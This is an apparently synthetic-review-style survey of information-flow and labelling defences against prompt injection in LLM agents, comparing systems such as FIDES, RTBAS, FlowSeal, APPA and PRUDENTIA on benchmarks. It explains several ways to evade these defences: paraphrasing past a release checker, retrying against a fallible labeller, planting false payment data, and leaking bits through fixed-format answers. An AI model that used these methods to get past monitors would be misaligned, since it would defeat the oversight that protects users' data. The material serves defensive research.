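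The attention screener's network classified 81% of its test data correctly, but no attack that violated the policy succeeded with either screener in the 629 AgentDojo security cases, because masking removes the untrusted text that a screener misses. Screener errors instead reduced task completion, which fell without attacks by 10% with the judge and 7.4% with attention. In Slack tasks, which often require the agent to act on web pages, completion fell to 22% and 33%, respectively. The software skipped any call that needed confirmation in these tests, so results would have been better if a user had approved some calls. Zhong and colleagues trained the attention network on 40 AgentDojo cases, so its results on the same benchmark may be inflated.

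They also wrote 37 tasks involving payments, flights and shopping to test whether the software asked before private data left.

| Method | Asked needlessly | Failed to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Mask all private data | 0 of 37 | 19 of 37 |
| Ask before every call | 11 of 37 | 0 of 37 |
| Model as judge | 3 of 37 | 4 of 37 |
| Attention | 6 of 37 | 4 of 37 |

A failure to ask usually meant the software had masked data the task needed, such as a card number for booking a flight. The masking spoiled the task but didn't leak the data.

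The screeners did worse at identifying which kinds of private data a call would release. The judge got the exact set right in 70% of calls and the attention screener in 57.3%, while assuming that every call released every kind was right in 56.7%. A confirmation prompt based on the attention screener would therefore often list the wrong kinds of data. Both screeners roughly doubled the running time on banking tasks, from 4.4 seconds to 9.7 for the judge and 8.7 for the attention screener.

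RTBAS's protection still depends on the initial labels. By default, it treats an unlabelled region as trusted and public, so masking never removes that region. Siddiqui and colleagues instead recommend giving unlabelled documents the strictest label.

### Tracing influence after the event

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which traces influence after an agent has finished. It can show an administrator that data reached a sink by an unexpected route, but it runs too late to block the call. It works from the agent's log and a file that names the sources and sinks, so someone still has to decide which tools bring in untrusted text.

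NeuroTaint builds a graph that connects each source to later steps, including data that the agent saves in one session and retrieves days later. For each sink call, it looks for evidence in this order:

1. A unique marker that the software attached to the source's text appears in the call.
2. The call shares enough wording with the source. The length of their longest common subsequence, divided by the length of the shorter text, must reach 0.15.
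3. The two texts have similar meanings, according to a model that turns each into a vector. The usual threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.60.
4. One part of the source has a similar meaning to the call. This catches a single relevant sentence in a long web page.
5. If none of these tests finds anything, a language model judges whether the agent would have made the same call if neutral text had replaced the source.

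The fifth test covers cases in which outside text changes the agent's choice of tool without appearing in the call.

Cai and colleagues also built TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, data from a source influences a sink. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 real flows and raised 16 false alarms. The 13 it missed were 10 of the 85 flows that depended on similar meaning and 3 of the 40 that depended on the agent's choices. Most false alarms involved outputs on the same topic as the source, or facts the model could have produced without it.

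The number of false alarms may be lower than it would be in a real audit. Cai and colleagues used a stricter similarity threshold, 0.95, for what they call safe controls. If these are the scenarios without a real flow, applying the threshold required knowing which scenarios had one, and someone auditing a real log wouldn't know that.

The version of FIDES in this comparison found 108 of the flows and raised 106 false alarms, but this probably isn't a fair measure of the original design. FIDES as Costa and colleagues describe it marks every call in an untrusted context as untrusted, even if the call contains no outside text. The version tested here looked for known paths between tools and missed many such calls. It also raised no alarms, true or false, in four of the 20 frameworks, which suggests that it didn't recognise their tools. Those four frameworks account for 40 of its 92 misses.

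The agents in the main test ran on gpt-4.1-mini. When they ran on Claude Opus 4.6 instead, NeuroTaint found only 54.7% of the expected flows, partly because the stronger model often stopped before calling the sink, leaving no flow to find. Opus was more useful as a second reviewer, judging which of NeuroTaint's 203 alarms were unsafe. It removed every false alarm, but the share of real flows caught fell from 93.5% to 89.5%.

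### A separate model that approves releases

When the agent tries to send something, FlowSeal intercepts the call with software that runs outside the agent. Recipients approved by the data's owner receive the output without a check, and blocked recipients receive nothing. For anyone else, the software gives a separate model the proposed output and the protected records that the recipient may not see, and the model answers SAFE or BLOCKED. The model doesn't see the conversation, so the recipient can't try to persuade it directly.

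Shim and colleagues prove that no protected record reaches an unapproved recipient unless this checker wrongly answers SAFE. The proof therefore leaves the checker's error rate as the central question. Their tests measure leaks from the whole system instead of individual verdicts, but they also ran the system with parts changed or removed. These results are for an attack that disguises a request for private data as shared work:

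| Configuration | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Checker always answers BLOCKED | 1.3% | 0% |
| Checker always answers SAFE | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| Agent gets no instructions about the privacy system | 8.8% | 74.4% |

The checker is clearly the main reason the system can tell harmless messages from leaks. But the last row suggests that it makes more mistakes than the 0.5% figure implies. The full system also tells the agent how to ask for permission, and a cooperative agent presumably sends the checker fewer dangerous drafts. Without those instructions, 8.8% of the sensitive items got out. Blocking every message to an unknown recipient still left 1.3% measured leakage, so a small part of the total must come from another route or from errors by the model that scored the tests.

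Leaks were also higher for less direct attacks, at 2.3% when the attacker learned facts by observing which entries the agent deleted and 2.2% when the request and the disclosure used different channels. Shim and colleagues say paraphrases are the checker's main weakness. The checker also blocks some harmless messages that mention a protected record without revealing what it contains.

The checker's verdicts can be unstable. In one log, the agent reworded a draft and asked for clearance, and the checker returned SAFE. When the agent then tried to post the text to the shared page, the checker returned BLOCKED. The second verdict prevented a leak, but the software would have sent the text if the checker had returned SAFE again.

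### The circularity objection

Information-flow control keeps enforcement outside the model because an attacker's text can influence a model. If a model reads that text and then sets the label, the attacker can try to influence the label instead. The policy engine still applies its rules correctly, but to a label the attacker may have influenced. The guarantee that untrusted text can't trigger a payment becomes probabilistic, because it now depends on the labeller not making a mistake.

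Shim and colleagues make the same criticism of defences that instruct the agent to protect privacy. It also applies to their own checker, though less strongly, because an attacker can't address the checker directly but can influence the draft it reads.

An average error rate is also a poor guide to what an attacker can achieve, because the attacker chooses the inputs and can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

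1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 20, this is about 18%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a labeller may reject every version of one request or accept a particular wording every time. In FlowSeal, the agent itself may make the extra attempts, since it rewrites and resubmits blocked messages.

People also mislabel data, so a model's errors aren't a sufficient objection by themselves. But a tool author's mistake usually predates the attack, and although an attacker may find and exploit it, they can't create a new one by sending an email. If a model labels each email as it arrives, any sender can try to cause a new error.

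### Which safeguards keep the guarantee

Isolating the labeller limits the damage if it is hijacked. If it has no tools and can give only a few permitted answers, an attacker can only make it return a wrong label. That may be all the attacker needs, so isolation lowers the risk but doesn't restore the guarantee. It helps more if the labeller reads only material that outsiders can't write, such as the user's request or a tool's reviewed source code. This prevents outsiders from causing errors, but the labeller may still choose the wrong label.

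Letting the model only tighten labels does keep a deterministic guarantee. If ℓ₀ is the label from an access list or a default, and m is the model's answer, the software uses

ℓ = ℓ₀ ⊔ m

Since ℓ₀ ⊑ ℓ whatever m is, the model can't weaken any protection that ℓ₀ gave. In Microsoft's example of a forgotten label, the default marked a file of passwords as public. A model that detected the passwords could have made the file private. If an attacker had fooled the model, the file would have kept its default label. However, an attacker, or a model that errs towards strict labels, can block useful work by tightening labels too much. And if the default is already the strictest label, the model can't change it, although this is where people most want its help.

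An administrator can relax such a default but cap what the model may grant, as *APPA* does with the ceilings on its casts. Suppose the model may choose any group of readers for a support ticket within the support department. The system then guarantees deterministically that nobody outside the department can receive the ticket, but it relies on the model to choose the right people inside. For security, this is the same as labelling every ticket "support department" and letting the model restrict it further. The administrator should therefore set a ceiling that would be acceptable even if the model granted the maximum every time.

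Permissive propagation and RTBAS keep a deterministic guarantee even though a model, the screener, proposes a milder label. The software makes that label accurate by removing every input whose own label is stricter. If the inputs were labeled correctly at the start, neither a mistaken nor a hijacked screener can put a stranger's text into a trusted context. An attacker may still influence which label the screener chooses. With four possible labels, that conveys at most two bits per step, which could be enough to make the agent overlook a warning in an untrusted email. FlowSeal's checker has no comparable safeguard, because the software sends the approved text unchanged.

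Alternatively, the model could suggest a label for a person to confirm. The software then guarantees that no label changes without that person's consent, but the person could still approve a wrong label and may be reading text that an attacker wrote to look harmless. Confirmation works better for tools than for messages. An administrator could check twenty inferred annotations against the tools' code and use them until the code or configuration changed, while an agent that reads a hundred emails a day would need a hundred confirmations daily.

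## Label creep: how cautious labels block useful work

Label creep is the build-up of restrictions on an agent's context as its planner reads more data. The context label only tightens, so the agent can end up unable to send a harmless message even if every initial label is correct. Over-tainting, which means labelling data more restrictively than its content or influence warrants, speeds up label creep.

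### Why reading more never unblocks a call

Because the combining rule intersects reader sets, once an item removes Marco from the context's permitted readers, he stays removed. Lost trust doesn't return either. *APPA* proves that if a call fails because of its recipients or the trust it requires, no further reading can make it pass. Looking for more information is sensible after most errors, but an agent that does so after such a refusal can only keep the label as it is or tighten it.

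Label creep eventually stops because each tightening removes at least one reader or lowers the trust rank. With n permitted readers at the start and k trust ranks, an agent's label can tighten at most n + k − 1 times. For a company of 200 people and two ranks, the limit is 201. An agent usually reaches the most restrictive label in far fewer steps, since reading one document open to three people removes the other 197 at once.

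*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways older information-flow systems limited label creep: tracking flows precisely through program code, splitting a computation into small compartments, and declassifying data under controlled conditions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats precise tracking through a language model as an open problem. Apart from permissive propagation and RTBAS, most agent designs therefore rely on compartments and exceptions.

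### Five emails and five replies

Suppose Alex asks an agent to answer five emails in order, and the mail tool requires permitted flow for every reply. The fifth reply must quote the sales figures from the third email. Each of the other replies needs only the email it answers.

| Email | Permitted readers | Context after reading, with one label per email | Reply, one label for the inbox | Reply, one label per email | Reply, fresh context per email |
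|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dana suggests a lunch date | Alex, Dana, Marco, Priya | {Alex, Dana, Marco, Priya} | blocked | sent | sent |
| 2. Marco asks for a room number | Alex, Marco, Priya | {Alex, Marco, Priya} | blocked | sent | sent |
| 3. Priya previews the sales figures | Alex, Priya | {Alex, Priya} | blocked | sent | sent |
| 4. Dana asks when Alex is free | Alex, Dana | {Alex} | blocked | blocked | sent |
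| 5. Marco asks for the figures | Alex, Marco | {Alex} | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Replies sent | | | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

A single label for the whole inbox has to be strict enough for every email in it. The intersection of all five reader sets is {Alex}, so the agent can't answer anyone, even about lunch. If each email has its own label, the agent can send three replies.

The fourth reply fails for a different reason. The email it answers has an accurate label, and Dana may read everything the reply needs, but the context still carries the restriction from Priya's figures. Finer initial labels wouldn't help, but starting a fresh context for each email would, because the agent would write to Dana without having read Priya's email.

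The fifth reply fails under every arrangement because it actually contains figures that Marco isn't allowed to see. Someone has to release those figures before the reply can be sent.

The order of work also matters. If the agent had started with Priya's email, its context label would have narrowed to {Alex, Priya} immediately, and with one label per email, only the reply to Priya would have gone out.

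### What FIDES loses on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks into three kinds by how much the planner has to learn from the data. In the first, the user's request alone determines the tool calls, as when the agent forwards three emails to a named person. In the second, the request still determines the calls, but the quarantined model has to read something, for example to summarise the emails. In the third, the next step depends on what the data contains.

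FIDES should be able to finish the first two kinds with its checks on, because they never require the planner to open an untrusted variable. The third kind usually does. Costa and colleagues left out the fixed-format answers that would let the planner learn a yes or no safely, so their results don't show how much such answers would help.

The following figures show the share of tasks that o1, an OpenAI reasoning model since overtaken by newer models, completed when there was no attack.

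| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that are of the first two kinds | 95% | 90% | 56% | 57% |
| Plain agent, no checks | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
| Plain agent, checks on | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% |
| FIDES, no checks | 77.5% | 75.0% | 78.8% | 79.0% |
| FIDES, checks on | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

Averaged over the four environments, the checks lowered the plain agent's completion rate by about 40 percentage points, and FIDES recovered 16 of them. In banking and Slack, the share of tasks FIDES completed was close to the share that falls into the first two kinds. This suggests that a better planner wouldn't gain much there under the same labels and policies. The match is only approximate, though, because AgentDojo also gives credit for lucky guesses and for tasks in which the right response is to do nothing. In office work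 and travel, FIDES completed far fewer tasks than its design allows, so a better model could probably complete more.

These comparisons are between two extremes. The checked agent could never ask anyone for approval, so a refused call stayed refused. The unchecked agent ran every call, as if the user had approved them all in advance. A deployed agent would normally fall between the two, and some of the tasks the checked agent missed would need only one decision from a person.

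The evaluation also provides little evidence about shrinking reader sets, the problem in Alex's inbox. Costa and colleagues hid data only when its integrity label was stricter than the context's, regardless of its confidentiality label. The figures therefore show how well hiding limits the spread of the "untrusted" label.

### Creep across several agents

Some systems divide a task among several agents, each with its own context. An agent that reads payroll data then doesn't restrict another agent that receives nothing from it. Gregory and colleagues, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, simulated how far this helps. Each run worked as follows:

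1. The program generated a random task, normally of 20 tool calls, in which some calls needed the output of others.
2. It assigned each call at random to one of five agents.
3. It marked some of the calls as sources of sensitive data.
4. It ran the calls in a valid order. When one agent needed another's output, the data travelled along the shortest chain of links between them, and every agent on the chain acquired the data's label and kept it.

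There were only two labels, low and high, and no way to declassify. The measure of harm was

utility loss = (calls that introduce or run under the high label) / (all calls)

Gregory and colleagues also calculated excess loss by subtracting the loss the same task would have if every pair of agents that had to exchange data were directly linked.

They compared ten arrangements, with ten million runs for each. When four of the 20 calls were sensitive, the excess was about 5 percentage points for a star (where all messages pass through one central agent), 4 for a hierarchy, 3 for a ring, and roughly zero for a mesh (where every agent can reach every other directly). A star does badly because the central agent acquires the high label the first time it forwards something sensitive, then attaches that label to everything it forwards afterwards.

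Across nine arrangements, utility loss tended to be lower when agents were more densely linked (rank correlation of −0.96). It tended to be higher when the average path between two agents was longer (correlation of 0.87 when ten calls were sensitive). Nine arrangements is a small sample, and the two features overlap because adding links shortens paths.

Increasing the number of agents from 5 to 20 also lowered the loss, because it divided the data among more contexts. But more agents need more links to monitor, from 10 in a mesh of 5 agents to 190 in a mesh of 20. Giving the sensitive calls to a few dedicated agents, such as one that handles all banking data, lowered the loss in every arrangement. This helped most where direct links kept the sensitive data from passing through other agents.

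Gregory and colleagues suggest that a sparse random network can come close to a mesh with 70% fewer links, but the network in their main test had only 30% fewer. Its nominal link probability was 0.3, but the program kept redrawing the network until all five agents could reach each other, and the final version had 70% of the possible links.

The simulation runs no language model, and it counts calls made under a high label instead of failed tasks. This count can overstate or understate how much work is lost. An agent may be allowed to read a second payroll file after the first, but the measure still counts that call as a loss. One blocked email may also ruin a task in which the other 19 calls succeeded. If ten of 20 calls are sensitive, the measure can't fall below 50% under any arrangement of the agents.

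Gregory and colleagues conclude that system design alone can't prevent the loss and that agents also need declassification. The conclusion is plausible, but the designs they tested differ only in how the agents are linked, how many there are and which tools each one has. In the simulation, an agent that receives data from another agent always acquires the data's label too. The designs that follow are meant to avoid this.

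### Handling data without reading it

FIDES shows how much a planner can do with data it hasn't read. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to find the Slack channel with the fewest messages and add Alice to it. Channel names and messages are untrusted, so a planner that read them could no longer add anyone. With variables, the task goes like this:

1. The planner requests the list of channels and receives a placeholder for each name.
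2. It passes each placeholder to the tool that reads messages. The results contain placeholders for the senders, recipients and text, but the planner can see how many messages there are.
3. One channel is empty. The planner passes that channel's placeholder and the name "Alice" to the tool that adds members.

The context stays trusted throughout, and the planner never receives the channel's name. It does receive each channel's message count, which anyone who can post can change. An attacker could therefore influence which channel the agent picks, but only in a task that involves comparing message counts.

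Hiding works within one conversation. If an agent keeps its conversation from Monday, Tuesday's work starts with Monday's context label. Deleting the history would clear the label, but the agent would also lose results the user wants to reuse.

*SPA* keeps the results without showing them to the planner. For each request, the planner writes a complete plan before any tool runs, as in CaMeL, and never sees what the tools return. Memory works in these steps:

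1. When a request is finished, the software stores each result in three parts: the value, its label, and a description. The description gives the data's format, its meaning, and the request that produced it.
2. For the next request, the planner sees only the descriptions. It had written the explanatory parts itself before seeing any outside data.
3. If an old result is relevant, the planner adds a step to the plan that retrieves it.
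4. Before anything runs, a checker works out the label of every step and rejects the whole plan if any tool call breaks its policy.
5. The software runs the plan and loads the old value together with its original label.

The label of a step with inputs x₁ to xₙ is

c ⊔ λ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(xₙ)

where λ(x) is the label of x, and c combines the label of the user's request with those of any conditions that decide whether the step runs. A value that the step doesn't use has no effect. If Monday's work involved Priya's sales figures and Tuesday's request is to tell Marco the time of a meeting, the message to Marco carries no restriction from Monday.

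Girrens and Wang, who designed *SPA*, split AgentDojo's 97 tasks into sequences of two to five requests. Where an earlier request had saved a result, the agent retrieved the right one in 95.4% of cases with label checks off and 89.9% with them on. Counting cases where the earlier request had saved nothing as failures lowers these rates to 80.1% and 73.4%. Hiding stored values from the planner reduced task completion only slightly, from 65.9% to 62.5%.

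The label checks reduced completion much more, from 62.5% to 35.3% on the split tasks and from 53.0% to 29.0% on the original ones. On the original tasks, the checker rejected about 53% of all runs, usually because a plan passed untrusted tool output to a tool that required trusted input. Unlike FIDES, *SPA* applies one trust requirement to all of a tool's inputs, though it lists separate requirements for each argument as a possible improvement.

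It is hard to tell from this test how much protection the label checks added in return for the lost work. The planner was a small model, gpt-5.4-nano, and writing the plan before reading anything had already stopped nearly every attack. Four of 949 attacks on the original tasks succeeded without label checks, and none succeeded with them. But the attacks were mostly instructions planted in tool results, and the benchmark rarely tests attacks that plant false data instead. For example, if a user asks the agent to pay an invoice that contains an attacker's account number, a fixed plan would send the money to the attacker, and only the label on the account number would stop the payment.

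### Branches that the agent throws away

A planner sometimes needs tools to work through untrusted material, for example to follow links in a public discussion. The quarantined model in FIDES has no tools, so it cannot do this. *APPA* instead lets an agent start a disposable copy of itself, called a branch, which can read the material and return a short answer in a fixed format.

Suppose a support agent has to read a public bug report and then update an internal database that accepts only trusted actions.

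1. Before reading anything, the main agent fixes the format of the answer: a ticket number, a severity from a list, and a component from a list.
2. The software starts the branch with a copy of the conversation so far and the main agent's current label. If the branch started with a clean label, an agent could use it to launder secrets it had already read.
3. The branch reads the report. Only the branch's label becomes stricter.
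4. The branch submits its answer, and the software checks the format. It accepts yes-or-no values, numbers within limits, entries from closed lists and short collections of these. It refuses free text.
5. The software discards the branch's conversation and gives the main agent the three values.

The main agent's label L stays the same if it abandons the branch without taking an answer. If it takes an answer v, its label becomes L ⊔ λ(v), where λ(v) is the label of v. The format check tests only the form of the answer, so text in a bug report can still cause the branch to choose "critical" for a trivial fault. The answer therefore stays untrusted unless the system's operators have decided in advance to trust answers of this kind, a decision called endorsement.

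The format limits how much an attacker can convey in one answer, but several answers together can convey more. With 10,000 possible ticket numbers, four severities and eight components, an answer has 320,000 possible values and can carry about 18 bits. If a branch had also read a secret and the system made the branch's answers public, five answers could carry a random 12-character password.

Discarding a branch doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email. *APPA* therefore keeps one log of completed actions for the main agent and all its branches, so an agent can't get around a rule like "send this only once" by sending a second copy from a branch.

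A branch also has to start before the restrictive read. *APPA* pauses any call that would tighten the context label, and the agent then either accepts the tighter label or picks another route. For instance, an agent about to open a customer's ticket is told that doing so will prevent it from filing a public bug report.

### How APPA performed

*APPA* reports tests with three 2026 models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash) on AgentThreatBench, an existing set of 24 tasks with attacks, and Bench-Corp, its own set of 20 office scenarios. In one Bench-Corp scenario, the agent has to confirm that an employee's record is on file, log a ticket, and then email a routine update to all staff. Reading the record restricts the agent's context to the few people allowed to see that record, which blocks the company-wide email even though the email contains nothing from the record.

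No attack succeeded in the 1,320 runs with *APPA*'s protections on. On Bench-Corp, the agents completed 535 of 600 runs, compared with 546 when *APPA*'s policies were open, so protection lowered the completion rate by less than two percentage points. To see what explained this result, the designers removed one feature at a time from the agent that used GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Version | Runs completed | Attacks that succeeded |
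|---|---|---|
| Open policies | 90.5% | 33% |
| Full protection | 88.0% | 0% |
| No branches | 56.5% | 0% |
| No list of remedies after a refusal | 35.0% | 0% |

The remedies in the last row are the options the software offers when it blocks a call, such as completing a required earlier step, removing personal details with an approved program, or asking an authority for permission. Each version lacked a different feature but still stopped every attack, so the features affect usefulness, not safety. The designers ran the full version before the other two protected versions, and they warn that the two losses interact, so they should not be added.

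Bench-Corp is a favourable test because its scenarios were designed to exercise *APPA*'s own features. On AgentThreatBench, which other people wrote, agents with *APPA* completed 510 of 720 runs, while a permissive control completed 646, a difference of about 19 percentage points. Part of the gap comes from scoring, because in three memory tasks the agent often gave a correct answer in the fixed format but without the exact phrase required to pass. A user who wanted a sentence might also object to those answers, so the problem isn't entirely in the scoring.

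The designers also ran two versions of FIDES from Microsoft Agent Framework. These completed only 36% to 46% of Bench-Corp runs, and 26% to 35% of the attacks succeeded. The comparison is weak evidence about FIDES as a method because, as the designers say, they wrote policies for these versions that left out several things Bench-Corp tests, including exact recipients, required order and single use.

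A smaller test shows the effect of that coarseness more clearly. The agent had to deliver records to authorised recipients and withhold them from others. Both FIDES versions blocked all 30 unauthorised deliveries but also all 30 authorised ones, because their policies didn't connect each record with its own recipients. *APPA* also blocked all 30 unauthorised deliveries, but it completed 24 of the authorised ones.

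*APPA* leaves out AgentDojo for two reasons. The first is that current models resist AgentDojo's attacks without any defence. GPT-5.6 Luna followed none of them in 160 office runs, while GPT-4o had complied in 31%. The second is that AgentDojo's tasks end soon after the agent has read something, so keeping the main context clean can't change the outcome. The first reason justifies not using AgentDojo to measure security, but it could still be used to measure lost work. The second seems too strong. In Costa and colleagues' Slack tests with o1, hiding untrusted text raised completion from 17.1% to 54.3% with checks on, so a clean context mattered there. Running *APPA* on the same tasks would have allowed a direct comparison with FIDES as its own designers had set it up.

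*APPA* lists an Archestra email address for its corresponding author, which suggests a company affiliation, and the design suits commercial gateways. An independent test on ordinary office work would be stronger evidence than either benchmark.

### Better labels, better structure or an exception

FIDES failed an office task on AgentDojo in which the user wants a password-reset link from the mailbox. The planner couldn't tell the genuine link from a stranger's, because Costa and colleagues had labelled the text of every email untrusted. A label based on the verified sender would help, but an attacker who took over a trusted company's account could then send a malicious link that would be labelled trusted.

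In a Slack task, the planner listed all the channels even though the user had already named the right one. The list was correctly labeled untrusted, so reading it made the planner's context untrusted too. Hiding the list, reading it in a branch, warning the planner beforehand or using a planner that avoids needless reads would each have saved the task. The same remedies would save the reply to Dana about when Alex is free.

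Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file, such as a bill, and do what it says, so the untrusted text has to determine the payment. If the file were hidden, the planner wouldn't know what to do. A branch could return a correctly formatted amount and account number, but the account could still be the attacker's. A better label would help only if the software had independent evidence of who wrote the bill. Otherwise someone has to decide whether the bill is genuine, just as someone has to decide whether Marco may have the sales figures.

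## Declassification and endorsement: the work left to people

When a label check blocks a call that the task needs, a person can make an exception in three ways:

- **Approval** lets one call run and leaves every label unchanged. Alex might let the agent send one particular reply to Marco.
- **Endorsement** changes data from untrusted to trusted. If Alex vouches for a customer's email, the agent may act on anything in it.
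- **Declassification** adds readers to a confidentiality label. If someone adds Marco to the readers of Priya's sales figures, every later message that draws on them may go to him.

Approving a blocked message also releases data, but only in that message.

### Ten tasks in one email

PRUDENTIA, an agent that Kolluri and colleagues built on top of FIDES, can ask the user for either an approval or an endorsement. They illustrate the difference with a harmless email containing ten to-do items, each of which needs a tool that requires a trusted context. The email is untrusted, so the software keeps it in a variable that the planner hasn't read.

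If the user endorses the email before the planner opens it, the planner's context stays trusted and the agent makes all ten calls without asking again. Otherwise, the context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve each of the ten calls separately.

The single endorsement is riskier because it covers the whole text, and the user gives it before seeing any of the calls. Suppose nine items are genuine and the tenth, which an attacker added, asks the agent to give an outside address access to a shared folder. A user who approves each call separately sees a prompt for that one and can refuse it, but a user who endorses the email has to spot the item in the text, because no later check will catch it. An instruction outside the list, perhaps in a quoted message further down, would also count as trusted.

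Asking the user for ten approvals instead of one is safer only if the user still reads the tenth prompt after approving the first nine. Kolluri and colleagues didn't test whether people check one email more carefully than ten calls.

Before opening an email, PRUDENTIA's planner chooses whether to ask for an endorsement, so instructions in the email's body can't influence the choice. If no restricted call will follow, an endorsement would waste the user's time. In one AgentDojo run, the user wanted a list of appointments and a password-reset link. The planner opened the email without an endorsement and showed the user the link. Showing the link needed no approval because the policies cover tool calls and not the agent's answer, so a false link would also have reached the user.

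PRUDENTIA has no option to declassify data. Kolluri and colleagues left it out because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, and approving a single call reflects that situation better than making a lasting change to the label.

### Counting how often an agent needs help

Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures of how much an agent relies on people. Let τᵢ be the sequence of tool calls the agent makes on task i, and let v(τᵢ) be the number of those calls that fail the policy check. For n tasks,

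- human-in-the-loop (HITL) load = the sum of v(τᵢ) over all completed tasks
- TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v(τᵢ) ≤ k) / n

TCR@k is the task completion rate with at most k human interventions per task. Suppose an agent attempts four tasks. It completes three, with zero, one and three interventions, and fails the fourth after five. Its HITL load over the completed tasks is 0 + 1 + 3 = 4. TCR@0 is 25%, TCR@1 is 50%, and TCR@3 is 75%.

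The load leaves out failed tasks because a user would probably stop an agent that was making no progress. But an agent can then get a low load by failing the tasks that need the most help, so the load means little without the completion rate.

### PRUDENTIA's results

The researchers compared four agents on AgentDojo without attacks. Basic asks for approval before every consequential call, while Basic-IFC asks only when a call fails the label check. FIDES also hides untrusted data in variables. PRUDENTIA adds endorsement and tells the planner about the labels and policies. Before opening a variable, the planner must explain why this is necessary and list the calls it expects to make afterwards.

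| Model | Measure | Basic | Basic-IFC | FIDES | PRUDENTIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | HITL load | 48.2 | 32.4 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| | Completed without help | 24.3% | 35.5% | 50.1% | 59.1% |
| | Completed with unlimited help | 62.5% | 62.5% | 64.3% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4o | HITL load | 59.4 | 39.4 | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| | Completed without help | 28.0% | 38.4% | 50.3% | 42.5% |
| | Completed with unlimited help | 72.2% | 72.2% | 56.3% | 61.4% |
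| GPT-5 | HITL load | 52.0 | 40.4 | 41.3 | 7.3 |
| | Completed without help | 35.1% | 43.4% | 57.1% | 72.7% |
| | Completed with unlimited help | 72.3% | 72.3% | 78.9% | 80.0% |

With o3-mini, labels alone removed about a third of the interventions without changing which tasks the agent could complete. Hiding data and planning around the policies removed about half of the rest. PRUDENTIA did best with GPT-5. It needed 7.3 interventions in total and completed almost as many tasks without help as with unlimited help.

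With GPT-4o, an older model without extended reasoning, PRUDENTIA needed three times as many interventions as FIDES and completed fewer tasks without help, but slightly more with it. Kolluri and colleagues think reasoning models handle PRUDENTIA's added complexity better. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA's load was roughly half of FIDES's (19.2 versus 36.8), but it completed slightly fewer tasks with unlimited help (73.2% versus 75.7%).

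The planning also uses more computation. For banking tasks with GPT-4o, the average cost was 0.4 cents for Basic-IFC, 1.5 cents for FIDES and 3.9 cents for PRUDENTIA. The researchers had not tried to reduce these costs, and a few cents is probably worth less than a person's attention.

They also used WASP, a benchmark in which an agent browses simulated GitLab and Reddit sites that contain planted instructions. The user's task is always to post a comment or upvote a post. Across four models, attacks diverted the Basic agent in 15% to 29% of GitLab cases and 36% to 61% of Reddit cases. No attack diverted PRUDENTIA, which never needed a person's approval, while Basic needed between 1.0 and 3.7 approvals per task on average. PRUDENTIA also completed at least as many tasks as Basic with every model, probably because the planted text never reached its planner.

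WASP doesn't test endorsement, because the agent can post a comment or upvote a post without reading anything a stranger wrote. Kolluri and colleagues say FIDES performs about as well as PRUDENTIA on WASP. AgentDojo's tasks that depend on untrusted content are a better test, and on those PRUDENTIA cut the load on people by up to 2.5 times.

### Do people refuse the right calls?

No people took part in these tests. On completed tasks, the researchers assumed that a user would have approved every blocked call. Their claim that no attack succeeds on AgentDojo also assumes that a person would stop any malicious call they were asked to approve. The researchers acknowledge that frequent prompts can lead people to approve without thinking, and leave the design of the prompts to future work.

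Normal use gives people a lot of practice in approving prompts. The HITL load counts only calls on harmless tasks, so approval was always the right answer. Suppose one task in 1,000 involves an attack that reaches a prompt. At the o3-mini rates, users of Basic would see about 500 harmless prompts for each malicious one, and users of PRUDENTIA about 170.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 93% of prompts according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands in these prompts are presumably harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, which suggests that they do read some requests. But they may reject a plan because it is poor work rather than because it is dangerous.

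In a controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A model that reviews commands in place of the user blocked 89% of the same commands.

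Anthropic ran this test to support a product that replaces manual approval. The testers also worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the assumption that people reliably stop attacks.

Many users avoid the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% have used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with coding agents and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent's actions had been approved automatically, and in 31, the prompts gave the user too little information. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains.

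Researchers found similar behaviour long before language-model agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises some of this work. Felt and others found in 2012 that few people paid attention to the permission screens shown when they installed an app. Böhme and Köpsell found in 2010 that people accept consent dialogs out of habit when they resemble familiar boilerplate. Akhawe and Felt's 2013 field study of browser warnings was more encouraging, since it found that a warning's effectiveness depends strongly on its design.

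Asking less often may not be enough to make people careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on a model to review them, and a third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

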